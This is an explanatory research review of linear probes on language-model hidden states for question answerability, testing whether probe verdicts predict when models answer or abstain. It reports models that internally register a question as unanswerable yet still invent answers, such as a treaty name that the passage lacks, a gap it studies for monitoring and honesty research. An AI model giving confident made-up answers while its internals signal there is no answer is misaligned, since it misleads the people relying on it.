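# Linear probes for answerability: does their verdict predict whether a language model answers or abstains?

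## What a probe reads, what a model does, and what it means for one to predict the other

A linear probe for answerability is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, taken when the model has just finished reading a question, to estimate whether the question has an answer. A question is answerable if it has a determinate answer, either from general knowledge or from a passage supplied with it, whether or not the model can find it. Such probes often separate answerable from unanswerable questions well, yet the same models still answer many of the unanswerable ones.

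*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) includes a reading-test question, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", that its passage does not answer. The passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Suppose a probe scores the question as unanswerable, but the model replies that the treaty was the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is recorded with the question as its plausible wrong answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch a representation-behaviour gap, in which the hidden states carry the information but the model's text does not reflect it.

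Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 80 billion parameters. These results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, a few thousand long in mid-sized models, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The list for one token after one layer is the hidden state, also known as the residual-stream activation. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, read the hidden state at the formatting tokens between the user's question and the reply. By then the model has processed the whole passage and question but has not started its reply, so the probe's verdict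 can count as a prediction of whether the model will answer or abstain.

The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

For a toy hidden state with two entries, h = (2, 1), weights w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is s = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Logistic regression, the usual training method, turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), here 0.82 for "unanswerable". It finds w and b by minimising the sum of −log p over the unanswerable training questions and −log(1 − p) over the answerable ones. Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, because a few hundred questions are too few to determine thousands of weights and the probe would otherwise memorise them. They use a weighted sum because a larger classifier might itself compute answerability from the content of the question. A weighted sum is less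 able to do this, though it can still rely on vocabulary or topic.

The mean-difference direction is a simpler alternative with no weights to fit. Lavi and colleagues average the hidden states of the unanswerable training questions and subtract the average for the answerable ones:

v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v = (2, −1). To classify a new question, Lavi and colleagues scale v to length one and take its dot product with the new hidden state. For h = (2, 1), the result is about 1.34. This is above a threshold of about 1.12, halfway between the scores of the two class averages, so the question counts as unanswerable. In practice, they tune the threshold on separate validation questions. In steering, researchers add the same vector to the hidden state while the model runs and check whether the reply changes.

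Papers often report how well such scores work as AUROC or balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. If two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two answerable ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75; guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can still make poor decisions if its threshold is in the wrong place. Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold, and is the average of the shares classified correctly in each class. On 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions, a classifier that labels everything answerable has 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy.

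### Four things that go by the name of certainty

"The model is uncertain" can mean at least four things, and a probe for one of them need not say much about the others.

Answerability is a property of the question. No one can answer "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?", however much they know. Whether a model knows the answer depends on the model. A question about a minor novelist's birthplace is answerable, but a given model may not have stored the answer. Correctness is a property of the particular answer, and a model can answer correctly without knowing the fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out that a model can often guess a person's nationality from the name without having learned it.

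Output confidence is a model's certainty about the wording of its answer, computed from the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, uses two versions. One is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores about −0.40. The other is the entropy of the first token, which is higher when the model spreads probability more evenly across the possible first tokens. Neither version measures whether the question has an answer.

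A researcher can also ask the model how confident it is. The model can estimate how likely it is to answer correctly before it answers, called P(IK) ("I know"), or how likely its answer is to be true afterwards, called P(True). In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model places its earlier answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", then separately chooses whether to commit to that answer or abstain. Confidence stated this way is part of the model's written output and may differ from the token probabilities.

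These distinctions limit how well an answerability probe could predict behaviour. Wagner sorts questions into three groups: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. A model that declines an answerable question it would have answered wrongly has behaved sensibly. But a perfect answerability probe will still mark that question as answerable, so the case will count as a disagreement between the probe and the model's behaviour.

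A model abstains when it declines to answer a question because the question has no answer or the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Declining a harmful request is a safety refusal. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" for both, while *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them.

### The question sets

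Yin, Sun and colleagues introduced the SelfAware dataset in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). They gathered 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators independently judged unanswerable, including "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" They took the 2,337 answerable questions from existing quiz and reading datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The two sets still differ in genre and vocabulary, and Wagner warns that a probe may be detecting that difference rather than answerability.

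KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) is larger, with 6,884 questions split almost evenly between known and unknown. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers write the unknown half for *Knowledge of Knowledge*, in six categories: the future, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguous questions. The known half again comes from existing datasets, so similar worries about vocabulary apply.

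In SQuAD 2.0, the source of the treaty question, a question counts as answerable if the given paragraph contains its answer. Crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions meant to be unanswerable from the paragraph, and they had to make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable, they found that 7% did have an answer in the paragraph.

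*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) contains about 8,400 real questions from one Reddit forum, roughly a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. One such question is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", since power plants do not store current. Taking the questions with and without false presuppositions from the same forum removes much of the difference in style between them. "I don't know" would be a poor reply to a question with a false presupposition. Yu and colleagues argue that the best response corrects the premise, so the behaviour to measure on CREPE is whether the model challenges the question. Annotators sometimes disagreed on whether the asker had actually made the false assumption.

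*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduces PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions built from a database of facts about people, places and works. These subjects range from famous to obscure, as measured by Wikipedia page views. PopQA can show whether a model abstains when it lacks knowledge, but it cannot test a probe for answerability because every question has an answer.

### How researchers label what a model did

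The easiest way to label replies as answers or abstentions is to match their text. Amayuelas and colleagues count a reply as uncertain if it contains one of a list of stock phrases or if a sentence-similarity program rates it close enough to one. Yin and colleagues use similarity with a cut-off of 0.75, and they acknowledge that their reference sentences come only from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, so the method may miss how other models hedge. Matching is even harder when a reply has to point out a false premise. Of 50 human-written comments on CREPE questions that Yu and colleagues analysed, 32% contained no telltale word such as "not" or "actually". Matching can also mistake an answer for an abstention when a reply opens with "I can't say for certain" and then gives a firm answer.

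A second language model can judge whether a reply abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the question and the reply and ask whether the reply is an abstention. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If its mistakes fall at random, even a probe that predicted every decision would appear to be right only 88% of the time. Mistakes that cluster on one kind of question are worse, because they can make a probe appear to predict behaviour when it does not. The labels also depend on how abstention is defined. Kirichenko and colleagues count a partial answer or a reply with caveats as abstention, but another team may count the same text as an answer. Wen and colleagues suggest giving such mixed replies partial weight.

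The last method uses the raw scores, or logits, that the model assigns to every possible first token before it writes a reply. Nguyen and colleagues collect the tokens that typically open an abstention, then subtract the highest logit among those from the highest logit among all other tokens. If the difference, Δ, is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. To build the list, they ran each model on 1,000 unanswerable questions not used in the experiment, recorded how the abstaining replies began, and checked the pooled tokens by hand. When choosing their direction, Lavi and colleagues track only the probability of the token "un", because they instruct the model to write "unanswerable".

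A model's first token can differ from the answer it goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token choices with written answers on multiple-choice survey questions and found that they disagreed in 66% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and in 13% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Models sometimes opened with "Sure", or favoured an option letter at the first token but then declined to answer in the text. That study used older models and a different task. On answerability questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that the sign of Δ matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases on average. This is good enough for most purposes, but the check has to be repeated for each new prompt and model.

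The first-token measure also shows how the probe and the model's behaviour can disagree. Apart from a constant, Δ is a weighted sum of the entries of the final hidden state, with weights d equal to the difference between the output weights of the two leading tokens. The probe's weights w need not point in the same direction as d. For example, the probe scored the toy state h = (2, 1) at 1.5, well on the unanswerable side, but if d = (1, 0.5) and the constant is zero, then Δ = 2.5 and the model answers.

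### Four tests of prediction

"The probe predicts behaviour" can mean several things, and the easiest one to satisfy is the least informative. In a hypothetical set of 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions, the probe classifies every question correctly, while the model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable questions and 10 of the answerable ones.

Across all questions, the probe predicts the model's behaviour. The model abstains on 60% of the questions that the probe flags as unanswerable and on 10% of the rest. The probe's verdict matches the model's decision on 150 of the 200 questions. But any accurate label of answerability, including the dataset's own, would predict that behaviour just as well.

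The probe flags all 100 unanswerable questions, so its verdict doesn't distinguish the 60 on which the model abstained from the 40 on which it invented an answer. The probe's raw score might still distinguish them, if it tends to be higher when the model abstained. The natural measure is an AUROC computed on the unanswerable questions alone, with abstentions as the positive class. This test matters most for the representation-behaviour gap because it holds answerability fixed and measures how well the score predicts whether the model abstains.

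A probe may pass both of these tests and still add no predictive information beyond output confidence. To check, a researcher fits one classifier that predicts abstention from output confidence alone and another that also gets the probe's score, then compares them on new questions. Averaging token probabilities over the reply can mislead here, because a model can write "I don't know" with very high token probabilities, so the average has a different meaning for abstentions than for answers. The same method can test whether the probe adds information beyond the question's wording, with a baseline classifier that sees only which words occur in the question.

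The evidence so far is correlational. Steering tests whether changing the signal changes the behaviour. If adding the unanswerability direction to the model's activations makes it abstain more, and adding random directions of the same size does not, then the direction can influence the decision. This does not show that the model relies on that direction without intervention. Lavi and colleagues compute a candidate direction for each layer and token position, then keep the one that most raises the probability of "un" on validation questions. Because that direction is chosen for its effect on abstention, it is more likely to pass the steering test than one from a probe trained only on answerability labels.

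Steering can also make a model decline everything, so a count of abstentions is not enough. Selectivity corrects for this:

selectivity = (abstention rate on unanswerable questions) − (abstention rate on answerable questions)

For CREPE, the two rates are how often the model challenges false premises and how often it challenges sound ones. The imaginary model above has a selectivity of 60% − 10%, or 50 percentage points, and a model that always abstains has a selectivity of zero. Some evaluations report only the first rate. For SelfAware, for instance, *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, so a model that always abstains would score 100%.

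Selectivity equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it also lets us compare the probe and the model on the same scale. If a model answered or abstained according to the verdicts of a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, its selectivity would be 80 points.

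## How well hidden states separate answerable from unanswerable questions

Most work on answerability probes builds on *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which found evidence that a model can represent a question as unanswerable even when it invents an answer. Later researchers have repeated this result on newer models and on questions without an accompanying passage. They have also found that, on some datasets, a classifier given only the words of the question does almost as well as the probe.

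### Questions about a passage

Slobodkin and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters: Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML. Besides SQuAD 2.0, they used Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The unanswerable questions in these two sets come with paragraphs that are close in meaning to the question but lack the answer.

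A separate logistic-regression probe for each model and dataset was trained on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions flagged as unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the probe flags). With an ordinary prompt, F1 ranged from 75.5% to 90.4%. A probe on the first layer, where the hidden state holds only the identity of a single token, never scored above 48.4%.

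The first layer is a weak baseline, because a classifier that flags every question as unanswerable would beat it. Such a classifier has perfect recall, so its F1 depends only on the share of unanswerable questions. Based on the test set sizes, its F1 would be about 67% on SQuAD 2.0, 57% on MuSiQue and 82% on Natural Questions. The probes clearly beat this on SQuAD 2.0 (82.8% to 90.4%) and MuSiQue (75.5% to 78.3%), but by much less on Natural Questions (85.5% to 87.3%).

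Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the last layer's hidden states in three dimensions. The unanswerable questions that a model had answered appeared to lie between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had declined. If so, a probe's raw score might help predict which unanswerable questions the model will answer. However, the evidence is visual, and the model computes its next token directly from the last layer. The hidden states there should therefore differ between questions the model is about to decline and questions it is about to answer, even if it has no separate signal for answerability.

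Lavi and colleagues found their best directions near the middle layers, further from the output. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and added a fourth dataset, RepLiQA, whose documents do not appear on the web, so that a model cannot answer from memory. They sampled 4,000 questions from each dataset, half of them unanswerable. Averaged over the two classes and the four datasets, the mean-difference direction scored an F1 of 83.7% for Llama and 82.4% for Gemma. A logistic probe scored 86.5% and 87.8%. Since they asked the models to use the word "unanswerable", the hidden states may partly reflect what the model was about to write.

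The mean-difference direction did better than the logistic probe when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Its recall fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for the logistic probe. One likely reason is that logistic regression can fit any regularity in its training set, including ones that don't exist elsewhere, while a difference of two averages is less flexible. The exception was MuSiQue, where the logistic probe transferred better.

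Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold. When Lavi and colleagues kept the direction but tuned the threshold on questions from the new dataset, scores averaged only 2.6% lower than those of directions computed from that dataset. Tuning the threshold requires labelled questions from the new domain, which a developer may not have.

Lavi and colleagues inspected 100 questions that the direction appeared to misclassify and judged that 26 were mislabeled in the datasets. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction itself, and most of the rest to unclear wording or to answers that appeared in the passage in a different context.

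### Answerability compared with output confidence

Wagner tested five models on SelfAware questions, which come without a passage. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions (120 of each for the 3-billion-parameter model). Wagner then trained logistic classifiers on either both versions of output confidence or the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

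Output confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions poorly, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.67 and no improvement in larger models, while the hidden-state probes scored 0.97 to 0.99. The gap was much smaller for predicting whether the model had answered an answerable question correctly. Output confidence scored 0.64 to 0.84 and the hidden state 0.59 to 0.88, with the hidden state worse in the two smallest models and better in the other three. The scores for predicting correctness are imprecise because the test sets were small and the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

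On a standardised scale, Gemma's output confidence averaged 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Its answerability score averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups. Low confidence therefore doesn't distinguish a wrong answer to an answerable question from an attempt at an unanswerable one. The answerability score does, but it barely separates correct answers from wrong ones.

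This grouping could be an artefact of the probe's training labels, which put correctly and wrongly answered questions in the same class. To test this, Wagner trained a new direction without any wrongly answered questions. It still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but separated them from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. A model that followed the probe's verdict would therefore still answer most of the questions it gets wrong because it lacks the knowledge.

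### How much of the signal is vocabulary

Vocabulary alone predicts most of the labels in SelfAware, because its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the question's words, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. An AUROC of 0.99 on this dataset is therefore less impressive than it would be if the two sets of questions had similar wording.

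CREPE is a harder test because both kinds of question come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner used 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 without. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for each dataset.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model if it can answer, P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
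| Logistic probe on hidden state | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Mean-difference direction | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |

The logistic probe scores much lower on CREPE than on SelfAware, but it still does better than the words of the question or the model's output confidence. It also does better than asking the models directly whether a question rests on a false premise, which gave AUROCs from 0.43 to 0.67.

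The comparison cannot show whether the drop from SelfAware to CREPE occurs because CREPE removes most of the difference in vocabulary, because its task is harder, or both. The task is harder because it requires factual knowledge. For example, a model can spot the false premise in a question about how power plants store current only if it knows that they don't store any.

Matched pairs of questions avoid this problem. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on six datasets. In its version of MuSiQue, each question appears once with a passage that answers it and once with a similar passage that does not. In another dataset, SUM, the pairs are maths problems that differ by a small edit. A word-based classifier failed on both, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.24. Across the passage and maths datasets, it scored at least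 44 points lower than the hidden-state probes, so the hidden states there must contain information beyond vocabulary.

It is less clear what the extra information is. Unlike a classifier that adds up word weights, a language model can compare the question with the passage. A probe on MuSiQue may therefore be detecting a weaker match between the two, which is a simpler property than unanswerability but usually accompanies it.

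SelfAware and KUQ have no matched pairs, and the word-based classifier scored 0.94 on each. When trained on one and tested on the other, it still scored 0.89 to 0.91. A probe that transfers between these two datasets may therefore have learned only a difference in style between answerable and unanswerable questions that is common to both datasets.

To remove some of this vocabulary signal, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the words of the question, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on what remained. On SelfAware, the AUROC fell from about 0.995 to between 0.81 and 0.92. The remaining signal is fairly strong, but part of it may come from genre differences that word counts don't capture.

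### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general check on probes. They worried that a probe may learn a task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the hidden state. They studied probes that label words by part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label goes with which word.

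Hewitt and Liang's linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the hidden states, because the network could memorise almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity of abstention defined earlier.

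*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution is therefore to memorise each word's label, so the control task may not be a fair comparison for a task that depends on context.

For answerability, an equivalent control might give each topic a random label and test the probe on new questions about the same topics. Kamiński and colleagues ran a simpler check by shuffling the labels across questions. Their probes' scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, which makes it unlikely that a leak between training and test questions inflated the real scores.

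Neither check would reveal the problem with SelfAware. A probe that detects genre rather than answerability would pass both, because it would do well on the real labels, which correlate with genre, and badly on random ones. Control tasks guard against probes that memorise, but finding a confound in the dataset requires a word-based baseline or matched pairs.

### Transfer between kinds of unanswerable question

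A question may be unanswerable because the passage leaves out a fact, because a maths problem omits a quantity, or because nobody knows the answer. If a probe detects answerability in general, training it on one of these types should let it detect the others.

The evidence that probes transfer between datasets is mixed. Kamiński and colleagues found good transfer between datasets of the same kind, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. But probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on the SUM maths problems, which is close to guessing. Transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 depended heavily on the layer, with AUROCs across models ranging from 0.66 to 0.94 at one choice of layer and from 0.38 to 0.94 at another.

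The SelfAware probe may have failed on maths problems because models represent questions whose answers nobody knows separately from questions with missing information, or because the probe relied on vocabulary that maths problems don't contain. After Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden state predictable from words, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, with a high of 0.80. This suggests that reliance on vocabulary partly caused the failure.

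They also compared the angles between the mean-difference directions for different kinds of question. The "nobody knows" direction differed clearly from the others in all six models, but this difference disappeared once they rescaled the hidden states to vary equally in every direction. They leave open whether the representations are separate.

Transfer was partial in other tests. Lavi and colleagues applied directions from passage questions to SelfAware and obtained an F1 of 46% to 57%, which rose to 71% to 79% after they adjusted the threshold. On CREPE, F1 reached only 59% to 62% even with an adjusted threshold. Wagner's SelfAware probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, almost as high as logistic probes trained on CREPE itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also scored 0.76 at separating factual questions about invented countries from the same questions about real ones. These results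 suggest that different kinds of unanswerable question share some signal, though much less than one would expect from the scores within a single dataset.

Answerability is even harder to detect in conversations. Kamiński and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time, and tested whether a probe could detect when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers in three of four models, so they sometimes ranked the messages backwards. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier given only the user's words reached 0.91.

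### Answerability or recall

Probes may also respond to whether the model is recalling stored facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect this recall, whether or not the result is true. The researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and divided the wrong completions into two groups.

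To test whether the model relied on what it associated with the subject's name, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the model had relied on these associations. Giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace is an error of this kind, because Obama has strong links to the city but was not born there. A small change meant that the name had contributed little, as when the model gives "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston without having any information about her.

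For Llama, existing detection methods separated the guesses from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on an association. Those errors made up 14% of completions about the most popular subjects and 1% of completions about the least popular.

Fine-tuning the model to abstain had the same difficulty. The model then declined to answer 82% of the prompts on which it had guessed, but only 33% of those on which it had followed a false association. The similarity between associated errors and correct answers partly results from how Cheang and colleagues sorted them. However, they also found it when they disrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which they had not used for the sorting.

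All of these prompts have true answers, so the experiment does not test answerability probes directly, but it suggests another explanation for the results on SelfAware. A quiz question about a named person may trigger recall, while "Did we invent math or discover it?" may not, and a probe could use that difference.

Recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The documents in RepLiQA are not on the web, so a model has no stored answers to recall, yet Lavi and colleagues reported F1 scores of at least 75.9% when they trained and tested on the same dataset. On SelfAware, Wagner's models got most of the answerable questions wrong, and the probe scored those questions much like the ones they got right. If the probe were detecting successful recall, it should have separated the two groups. It could still be detecting attempted recall, since a false association can resemble a true memory.

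Another test by Wagner shows that hidden states carry information about familiarity. The items were all about national capitals and differed only in the country. Classifiers that read internal activations separated obscure countries such as Nauru from well-known ones with AUROCs of 0.98 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.80 in Qwen2.5 3B, while output confidence scored about 0.5. But Nauru has a seat of government that anyone can look up, so a perfect answerability probe would treat these countries alike. A probe that flags a question about Nauru is detecting the model's lack of knowledge, which may be more useful than answerability for deciding whether to abstain.

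In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for separate signals of uncertainty and error in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. On four-option exam questions, they searched for features that were more active when the model was uncertain, wrong, or both. In Llama, they found 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to error and 102 to both.

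Patel and colleagues then switched off individual features. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points. Removing a feature linked only to error changed accuracy by 0.03 points on average, so a feature can correlate with mistakes without measurably affecting the output. The categories are not very stable, though. With a looser definition of "uncertain", only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in their category.

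Three of the features linked to both uncertainty and error predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for output confidence. Using these features to decide when to abstain raised accuracy more than letting Llama decide. When Patel and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama chose it for 619 of 7,021 questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 63.7%, up from 61.9% on the full set. When the researchers instead used the three features to decline 728 questions, accuracy on the rest was 66.0%.

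## Probe verdicts and model behaviour compared on the same questions

Testing whether a probe predicts a model's behaviour requires the probe's scores and the model's replies on the same questions. Few studies publish the counts needed for this comparison, and the results range from no link to a moderate one.

### Llama 3.1 8B on SelfAware

The fullest set of counts comes from an informal study of one model, published as a forum post. The experimenters gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all 3,369 SelfAware questions and saved its hidden state at the last token of each prompt, in all 32 layers. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each layer and had a small language model label every reply as an answer or an abstention. By about layer 15, the probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, though some of that reflects the different vocabulary of SelfAware's two halves. The replies looked very different:

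| Questions | Abstained | Answered | Total | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 252 | 780 | 1,032 | 24.4% |
| Answerable | 641 | 1,696 | 2,337 | 27.4% |

The model declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its selectivity, the first rate minus the second, was −3.0 percentage points. The sampling error is about 3 points either way, so the result is compatible with no relationship between answerability and abstention. If the model had followed the probe's verdicts, its selectivity would have been about 95 points.

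Even a perfect answerability probe's verdicts would have matched the model's decision to answer or decline on only 1,948 of 3,369 questions (57.8%). These were the 252 unanswerable questions that the model declined and the 1,696 answerable ones that it answered. Guessing that the model would answer every question would have been right 73.5% of the time.

Many of the 641 abstentions may have been sensible, because the model might otherwise have answered wrongly. Wagner's models, which included Llama 3.1 8B, got most of SelfAware's answerable questions wrong. The experimenters did not score the answers for correctness, so their counts cannot confirm this explanation.

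The study also allows the stricter test, which uses only the unanswerable questions. The experimenters projected each layer-15 hidden state onto a mean-difference direction, where a positive score meant answerable. The average score was −1.47 for the questions the model declined (standard deviation 1.24) and −1.82 for those it answered (standard deviation 1.05). On average, the probe therefore rated the questions the model answered as more unanswerable than the ones it declined.

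If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply an AUROC. Take one random question from each group. The difference between their scores has a mean of −1.47 − (−1.82) = 0.35 and a standard deviation of √(1.24² + 1.05²) = 1.62. The chance that this difference is positive is

Φ(0.35 / 1.62) = Φ(0.215) ≈ 0.59

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. In about 59% of such pairs, the question that the model answered has the more unanswerable score. Measured in the expected direction, with abstentions as the positive class and a higher score meaning "more unanswerable", the AUROC is 0.41. The difference in means is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to predict individual replies.

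The experimenters suggest that the most unanswerable questions may be silly ones that draw the model into a less serious persona. A more ordinary explanation is that the model responds differently to different genres of question. In both groups, the model abstained more on questions that scored as more answerable, though the pattern was weaker among the answerable questions, which averaged 1.56 when the model abstained and 1.43 when it answered. This would happen if the direction partly measures how much a question resembles a quiz question, and if Llama says "I don't know" mainly to quiz questions about facts it lacks. A philosophical question invites a discussion, which the judge may count as an answer.

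The result also conflicts with the plots by Slobodkin and colleagues, where the unanswerable questions that a model answered seemed to lie closer to the answerable ones. But those plots came from the last layer of other models, while the forum study used a middle layer.

### A probe for the abstention itself

The experimenters trained another set of probes to recognise correct abstentions (those on unanswerable questions). The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 74.1%, and the experimenters concluded that the model only weakly represents its choice to abstain. That conclusion depends on which questions they used for training, which the post does not make clear.

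Suppose the evaluation used all 3,369 questions, with the 252 correct abstentions in one class and the remaining 3,117 questions in the other. A rule that flagged every unanswerable question would catch all 252 correct abstentions and correctly leave 2,337 of the other 3,117 questions (75.0%) unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. A score of 74.1% would then be worse than that of a rule that ignores the model's behaviour.

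That would be odd, because the same hidden states reveal answerability almost perfectly, but class imbalance could explain it. The model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, so a logistic classifier whose only input was answerability would give each of them about a 0.24 probability of being declined. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would flag none, and its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The post does not say whether the training gave extra weight to the rarer class.

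If the experimenters instead used only the unanswerable questions, guessing would score 50%, and 74.1% would mean that the hidden states hold useful information about which of these questions the model will decline. That would be more interesting, since the answerability direction predicts so little on those questions. But the post describes the comparison class as everything other than correct abstention, which fits better with training on all the questions.

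A model may still represent its decision even if a probe predicts that decision poorly. The first-token margin between answering and abstaining is close to a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so a linear probe on the last layer should be able to predict the decision when the first token determines it. If the probe fails in those cases, it probably has too few examples, a badly placed threshold or noisy labels.

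### How far the labels can be trusted

The judge was Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which is less than half the size of the model it was judging. The experimenters compared 15 randomly chosen labels with their own reading and agreed with all of them. But a judge that is wrong 18% of the time would pass this check about once in 20 attempts. A random sample of 15 would also contain, on average, only one correct abstention.

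Random labelling errors alone could not have produced the measured selectivity of −3 points. If the judge reversed 18% of labels in both rows of the table, the measured selectivity would be 64% of its true value, so a true selectivity of 50 points would be measured as 32.

Labelling mistakes could distort the selectivity estimate much more if they cluster on particular kinds of reply. For example, 200 of the 641 apparent abstentions on answerable questions might really be answers, and 200 of the 780 apparent answers to unanswerable questions might really be discussions that declined to commit. The abstention rates would then be 43.8% on unanswerable questions and 18.9% on answerable ones, a selectivity of 25 points. Those 400 mistakes would be 12% of the labels, and a check of 15 labels would have about a 15% chance of finding none of them. The study is therefore good evidence that this model's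 abstention is far less accurate than the probe, but weak evidence that its selectivity is zero or negative.

### Evidence that hidden states track abstention

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that a different signal was more closely linked to model behaviour. They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answerable questions. For each model, they computed a mean-difference direction between the questions the model went on to answer correctly and the rest. This correctness direction estimates, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be right.

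The direction trained on trivia questions predicted whether the models would answer new ones correctly, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83. It also worked on questions about which country a city is in (0.73 to 0.88), but hardly at all on the school maths problems in GSM8K (0.50 to 0.60). The models' own confidence estimates, given as percentages, did worse on the trivia (0.50 to 0.64). A classifier given only a numerical summary of the question's text beat the direction on trivia in five of the six models, but transferred less well to other subjects.

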